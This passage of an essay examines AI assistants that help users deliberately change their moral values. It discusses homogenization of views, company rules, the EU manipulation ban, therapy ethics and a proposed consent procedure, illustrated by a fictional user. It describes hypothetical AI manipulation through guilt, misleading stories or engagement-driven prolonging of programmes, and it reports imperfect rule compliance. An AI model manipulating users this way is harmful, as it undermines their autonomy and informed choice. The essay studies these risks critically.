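Good evidence supports the first premise. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models' advice on real dilemmas with human judgements. The models' advice matched those judgements where most people agreed, but it drew on a narrower set of values and failed to reflect the range of opinion where people were divided. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) cites other studies in which models showed consistent value preferences, and warns that these preferences may suit some users' values better than others'.

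The second premise covers two effects. One is a shift in the average. If an assistant raised the scores of 200 million people on the Moral Expansiveness Scale by one point each, none of them would notice. But suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12.3, and that people vote to ban cages for hens if they score above the original average. Then about 3 per cent of them, or some 6 million people, would change their vote.

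The other effect is a loss of variety, which can happen even if the average stays put. Suppose that each year the assistant closes a tenth of the gap between every user's score and the average. After five years, the standard deviation is

12.3 × 0.9⁵ = 7.3

The share of people who score more than 24.6 points above the average has fallen from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,800. Reformers tend to come from this group. Anthis and Paez give the examples of Jeremy Bentham and Mill, who between them argued for abolishing slavery, for the equality of women and for considering animals when few others did.

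Nobody has shown that real effects accumulate like this. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* made some moral judgements stricter and others more lenient, but its designers had instructed it to shift them. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a finding closer to ordinary use: ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but also more like one another.

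*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looked at messages people sent to chatbots and found sudden, lasting falls in the variety of concepts in those messages after OpenAI released new versions of GPT. This fits a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and learn from the result. But the mix of users and tasks may also have changed on those dates, and what people type into a chatbot is a poor measure of what they care about.

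Variety in moral views isn't always worth keeping. Nobody misses the range of opinion that once existed about slavery, and someone certain that wider circles of moral concern are better could likewise welcome a population that agreed. Williams imagines benevolent aliens, better than us at running peaceful societies, who offer to painlessly remove our prejudices along with some of our cultural peculiarities. He asks whether opponents of "speciesism" would want us to accept the offer on principle. One good reason to hesitate is that the aliens might be wrong, and the staff of an AI company are more likely to be wrong than the aliens. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) adds that uniformity harms minorities first, and then everyone else, as people lose the ability to consider alternatives.

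Competition might seem to solve the problem, since people can choose among several companies' models. But *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) suggests why: whatever their makers do afterwards, the models all start by learning the statistical regularities of language. Suppose five models have equal shares of the users, and each has a leaning of typical size 1. If the leanings are unrelated they partly cancel, and the typical push on the whole population is

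√(1/5) = 0.45

But if any two of them have a correlation of 0.8, the typical push is

√(0.8 + 0.2/5) = 0.92

which is hardly better than having one model.

Letting users choose the leaning is more promising, and a requested change already works this way. Ana goes in one direction and Ben in another, so an assistant that helped them both would preserve more variety than one that only widened people's concern. The argument from scale is therefore strongest against a widening-only rule and against leanings that nobody asked for, but it still has some force when users choose. Most people will probably keep the company's default setting. And if a million people choose to care more about hens, they may all hear the same three arguments, which they did not choose.

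An assistant could also give balanced arguments. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that a prompt encouraging models to consider a wider range of values greatly reduced the difference between the models and people. But somebody has to decide which views to include, which is hard in cases like Sebo's microbes. If everyone hears the same balanced summary, they may also all settle on the same moderate view.

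Other people are a better source of variety. If the assistant sends Ana to a hen sanctuary, a local farmer and her own sister, she will hear things that no other user hears. A company could also check whether its users are growing more alike. Once a year it could give the Moral Expansiveness Scale to a random sample of willing users and a similar group of non-users, and publish the spread of the scores as well as the average.

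## Rules for assistants and lessons from therapy

AI companies publish rules for how their assistants should treat users, and European law bans some manipulative AI systems. These rules cover manipulation but contain very little about people who ask for help changing their own values. Psychotherapists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and doctors who give patients psychedelic drugs now face it too.

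### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic calls it a crucial part of Claude's training but warns that Claude won't always live up to it.

*Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". Ana's feelings about chickens seem to fall within her purview. Ben's feelings about strangers seem to fall within his, but Claude must also give weight to the interests of people outside the conversation, including the strangers who receive his donations.

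Claude should also look for the goal behind a request. If Ben asks to care less so that he can sleep, he may need help with sleeping. If Claude decides not to help with something, it has to say so, rather than give Ben weak exercises and let him think they are its best.

The constitution holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep, and rules out even white lies. Claude may influence people with evidence, arguments and emotional appeals, as long as the appeals are accurate and relevant. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses, and it should be suspicious of any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. An honest film about hens meets this standard, but the remark about Ana's kindness doesn't.

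The rules on reliance are harder to apply to Ana. Askell and Carlsmith accept the kinds of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. But Ana would be reflecting with the same values she wants to change. On reflection, she might reject months of daily messages about hens now, but approve of them once they had worked. The constitution doesn't settle which of these reflections counts.

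It is also unclear how neutral Claude should be. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on contested political topics such as abortion to itself, but the constitution doesn't specify whether eating meat is one of these topics. The constitution also lists the welfare of non-human beings among the things Claude should weigh, so Claude may lean towards the change Ana wants. Claude has no instructions on whether to correct for that.

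### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read literally, that would have been a problem for Ana, who wants the assistant to help change her mind. By February 2025, OpenAI was telling its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to try to understand the user's own goals. This suits Ana better because changing her mind is her own goal.

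The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec came out in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Its five underlying values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

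Some rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* are defaults that users can change, while others are fixed. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists red lines for all the company's models, including a promise not to allow their use for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the latest version with an older one, reports that the red lines haven't changed. Ana could therefore ask for two weeks of one-sided evidence, since a balanced presentation is only a default, but she couldn't authorise manipulation. The red line doesn't define manipulation, so it is unclear whether an assistant could use guilt if she understood the method and asked for it.

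The new version also covers regret. If a user may later wish they hadn't sent an angry email, the assistant can point that out and help them reflect. But it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. If Ana wants to stop in September, the assistant must stop, even if it expects that by Christmas she would be grateful to have continued.

This passage assumes that people have "deeper commitments" that reflection can reveal. That works for angry emails, because the sender's commitments stay much the same overnight, but Ana's may change during the months she spends reflecting on them. Her request is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

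Models don't always follow their rules either. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. OpenAI has released newer models.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all of these are true:

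1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she otherwise wouldn't have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, to another person or to a group of people.

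An assistant on sale in Europe meets the first condition, and whether it meets the second depends on its methods. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which has openly stated aims, relies on accurate information and leaves people free to decide. The guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques during training, even if nobody intended it. Software that learned to send Ana misleading stories because they raised her score could therefore meet the second condition.

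The third condition is about decisions. Any help the assistant gives Ana will probably lead her to make decisions she otherwise wouldn't have made, because that is the point of her request, so the question is whether the assistant impaired her ability to make an informed decision. An invented story about a grieving hen might well do that. But if the assistant changed Ana's values and she behaved as before, the ban might not apply at all.

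Ana's case is least likely to meet the fourth condition. Eating lentils isn't a significant harm, even if the assistant tricked her into it, so the remark about her kindness is probably legal. Harm to chickens doesn't count, because the Article protects only people. If a company used deception to make farm workers indifferent to hens, the ban wouldn't apply unless this harmed the workers or other people.

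The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that helps people stop smoking. Quitting is unpleasant, but the discomfort passes and the health benefits outweigh it, so the guidelines don't count it as significant harm. This reasoning is hard to apply to Ana. If she became distressed in supermarkets, people would disagree about whether anything outweighed her distress, because they disagree about how much chickens matter.

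The Act's preamble allows psychological treatment that follows the law and medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. Ana isn't ill, so this doesn't cover her, and Article 5 doesn't specify what difference her consent makes. Honest and open methods would probably be legal even without her consent. If a deceptive method seriously harmed her, her general request would be a poor defence.

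### Therapists and their clients' values

Psychotherapists have long known that they can change their patients' values without meaning to. In *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955), the psychologist David Rosenthal compared 12 patients with their therapists on questions about sex, aggression and authority. Patients who improved tended to move towards their therapist's values during treatment, while those who didn't tended to move away.

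Twelve patients is very few. Later studies found similar patterns, but Kelly (1990) reviewed them in *The Role of Values in Psychotherapy* and found the link with improvement clearest when the therapists judged who had improved. A therapist may think a patient is getting better partly because the patient has started to agree with her. People in distress may also give unusual answers that become more ordinary as they recover, which would bring their answers closer to those of most therapists without any influence from the therapist.

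AI developers could make the same mistake. If a company used one model to help Ana and a similar model to judge her progress, the second might count her agreement with the first as progress.

Researchers usually call this pattern value convergence. Tjeltveit (1986), in *The Ethics of Value Conversion in Psychotherapy*, prefers "conversion" because only the client changes. He thinks some influence on values is a proper part of treatment. A therapist who helps someone afraid of leaving the house has to assume that being able to go out is good. Changing a client's moral, religious or political views is harder to defend, since the client usually came for something else and the therapist may have no expertise in those subjects.

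Allen Bergin argued in *Psychotherapy and Religious Values* (1980) that therapists can't be neutral, as some had hoped to be, because all therapy relies on values, and that they should therefore be open about theirs. This openness lets clients take their therapist's influence into account, though a client who admires her therapist may adopt the therapist's values faster once she knows them.

The American Counseling Association's *Code of Ethics* (2014) tells counsellors not to impose their values on clients or refer clients elsewhere solely because of those values. By that standard, an assistant shouldn't turn Ben away just because its developers favour wide moral circles. It could still refuse to help someone become cruel, because that refusal would be based on the danger to other people.

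The rule against imposing values doesn't forbid helping Ana, because she asked for the change. An assistant could still impose values on her by going further than she wanted, for example by trying to turn her into an activist. If a counsellor did this, Ana could complain to the counsellor's supervisor or licensing board, but she has no equivalent body to complain to about an assistant.

### What psychedelic patients should know

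Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, can affect more than the illness a doctor wants to treat. In *Mystical Experiences Occasioned by the Hallucinogen Psilocybin Lead to Increases in the Personality Domain of Openness* (2011), MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths report giving it to volunteers under controlled conditions. Those who had a mystical experience increased in openness, a trait that includes curiosity and tolerance of other views, and were still more open than before over a year later.

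Smith and Sisti (2021) argue in *Ethics and Ego Dissolution* that this calls for more than ordinary consent. They think doctors should tell patients that the drug may cause lasting changes in personality and outlook, and that the experience may be hard to imagine beforehand. L. A. Paul raised this second difficulty for all transformative experiences.

*With Great Power Comes Great Vulnerability* (Villiger and Trachsel, 2023) warns that a therapist's casual remark during a psychedelic session could have an unusually strong influence on what the patient believes afterwards. This concern rests on one prominent theory, that psychedelics loosen firmly held beliefs, which would make patients more open to suggestion.

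*Distinctive but Not Exceptional* (Cheung, Earp and colleagues, 2025) warns against holding psychedelics to a different standard just because they seem unusual. Other treatments and many ordinary experiences also change people's outlook, and similar risks should get similar warnings. This seems right, but clinicians should still tell patients about changes that are reasonably likely. It is uncertain how likely changes in moral values are, because studies of openness don't measure them. A warning can also help cause the change it describes, since people's expectations affect what they experience.

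Patients who take psychedelics usually want relief from an illness, and a change in outlook is a possible side effect. Ana wants the change in outlook, so an assistant would have to warn her about other effects, such as shifts in her politics or arguments with her family. She also has an advantage over these patients because she can end a conversation whenever she likes and think about it before starting another, whereas a psilocybin session lasts about six hours and can't easily be stopped.

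### A proposed procedure

These rules and practices suggest a procedure for requests like Ana's. It is only a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

| Step | Where the idea comes from | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask why the person wants the change | The constitution's search for the goal behind a request | Ben wants to sleep, and loses his concern for strangers |
| 2. Name the target and the likely costs | Consent to psychedelic treatment | Ana becomes fonder of trees, or gets into family arguments she didn't expect |
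| 3. Disclose the means | The European Commission's account of lawful persuasion | The assistant uses guilt or secretly tunes its messages |
| 4. Present the case against | OpenAI's rule against steering users | Ana mistakes one side's evidence for all of it |
| 5. Proceed in steps, with pauses | The contrast with a drug that nobody can switch off | Ana notices a bad effect only after she has got used to it |
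| 6. Involve other people | The constitution's concern that users have other support | The assistant becomes Ana's only adviser |
| 7. Keep a record of the starting point | The studies in which therapists judged their own success | Ana can't tell how much she has changed, or in what direction |
| 8. Stop on request | Patients' right to withdraw consent | The assistant keeps pushing after she objects |

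Ana should write the record before she sees any films, because people tend to misremember their old opinions as closer to their new ones. She should hear the case against before she starts and again at every pause. She should also know that by the third month, an argument that would have stopped her at the beginning may no longer bother her.

The eighth step applies even if Ana has told the assistant in advance to ignore her objections, except in rare cases when something is temporarily impairing her judgement.

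The procedure would be out of place for someone who only wants a recipe without meat. Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary warnings and condescension among the faults they don't want in Claude. An assistant could answer ordinary questions about animals as usual and suggest the procedure only when someone wants a programme to produce a lasting change in their moral concern.

The assistant also has to follow the procedure reliably. Suppose it carries out each step correctly 87 per cent of the time, the compliance rate in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that mistakes in different steps are unrelated. The chance that it gets all eight right is

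0.87⁸ = 33 per cent

A company shouldn't rely on the model's memory for the most important steps, even though newer models may do better and some mistakes would be trivial. It could build the pauses and the stop button into the app itself.

### Ana tries it

Ana writes that she wants to care more about chickens. The assistant asks what made her want that. "I watched a film shot inside a chicken farm," she replies. "I believed all of it, and then I had chicken for dinner."

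It asks what would be different if this worked. She says she would be a better person. It asks for something she could notice, and after some thought she writes that when she picks up a pack of chicken, she wants to think about the bird and take it into account. She doesn't want to become a vegan or stop going to Sunday lunch at her sister's.

The assistant tells her that shopping may become unpleasant, that lunch may be awkward anyway, and that some of her other views could change too. It offers her an account by a woman who keeps hens, a short film and a visit to a sanctuary, and explains why it chose each one. It also says it won't try to make her feel guilty.

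"Wouldn't that work?" Ana asks.

"It might," the assistant replies, "but you'd be reacting to me more than to the hens."

Then the assistant gives her the case against. Some philosophers think people may reasonably put humans first, and nobody knows exactly what a chicken feels. One shopper also has little effect on how many birds farmers raise, so Ana could make herself unhappy without helping any of them. She hadn't considered that last point, and the assistant suggests that she sleep on it.

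She comes back two days later and still wants to try. She places the cow, the chicken and the fish at the fringes of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, writes down what she ate that week and saves the file on her own computer. She also tells her sister, who thinks it is strange to ask a computer for this but agrees to tell her if she becomes unbearable.

After three weeks the programme pauses, and the assistant asks her to read the file before deciding whether to continue. She now thinks about the bird most times she shops. She has also started avoiding lunch with her colleagues, which she didn't want, so she drops the films and keeps the visits.

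In the seventh week she writes, "I'd like to stop now."

"All right," the assistant replies. "I won't bring it up again unless you do." It doesn't ask for a reason or remind her how far she has come. A month later she asks for a roast chicken recipe, and the assistant gives her one.

### Where the procedure fails

The procedure assumes an adult who can judge what she is agreeing to. A 14-year-old might answer every question sensibly and still have little idea of what the change would mean for her in ten years. It is also harder to involve other people, because the obvious choice is her parents, and she may be asking because she disagrees with them. An assistant can give her facts and arguments on both sides, but it shouldn't run a three-month programme to change her values unless a responsible adult knows about it. OpenAI added separate principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec in December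 2025, but an assistant often has to guess how old someone is. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, but again only where significant harm is likely.

The procedure also doesn't suit someone in a crisis. Suppose Ben writes at three in the morning that he wants to stop caring about anybody. He may be exhausted, or severely depressed and thinking of suicide. The assistant should ask him directly whether he is safe, help him reach someone who can be with him, and wait until he is well before helping him change his values. If he hides how bad things are, the first step won't reveal it, though a friend who saw his face might notice.

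A user who is free to stop at any time may still agree to every new stage because she depends on the assistant and would miss the conversations. Her agreement is then weak evidence that she wants the change. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a summary of the study by Sharma and colleagues, reports that conversations with the potential to undermine users' judgement appear to be becoming more common. The reason is unclear, and one possibility is that the mix of users who give feedback has changed. An assistant could make the pauses long enough for Ana to find out whether she still thinks about hens when nobody is asking her to. If she can't bear a two-week pause, it should end the programme and encourage her to talk to someone else.

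Companies also have a financial reason to prolong the programme. Suppose a company tests two endings on 1,000 subscribers each. In the first, the assistant says goodbye after 12 weeks, and 300 people renew. In the second, it suggests a new animal to care about every month, and 450 renew. A company that judges the endings by renewals will choose the second, although no user asked to care about more animals. The pauses make this easier because the company can use each one to offer something new.

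Therapists face a similar temptation when clients pay by the session. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires them to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, but Anthropic, which writes that rule, also earns money from subscriptions. A company that offered Ana this kind of help could agree on an end date with her at the start and let only her extend it. It could also exclude these conversations from its usage and renewal targets, and pay an outside auditor to check that it had.
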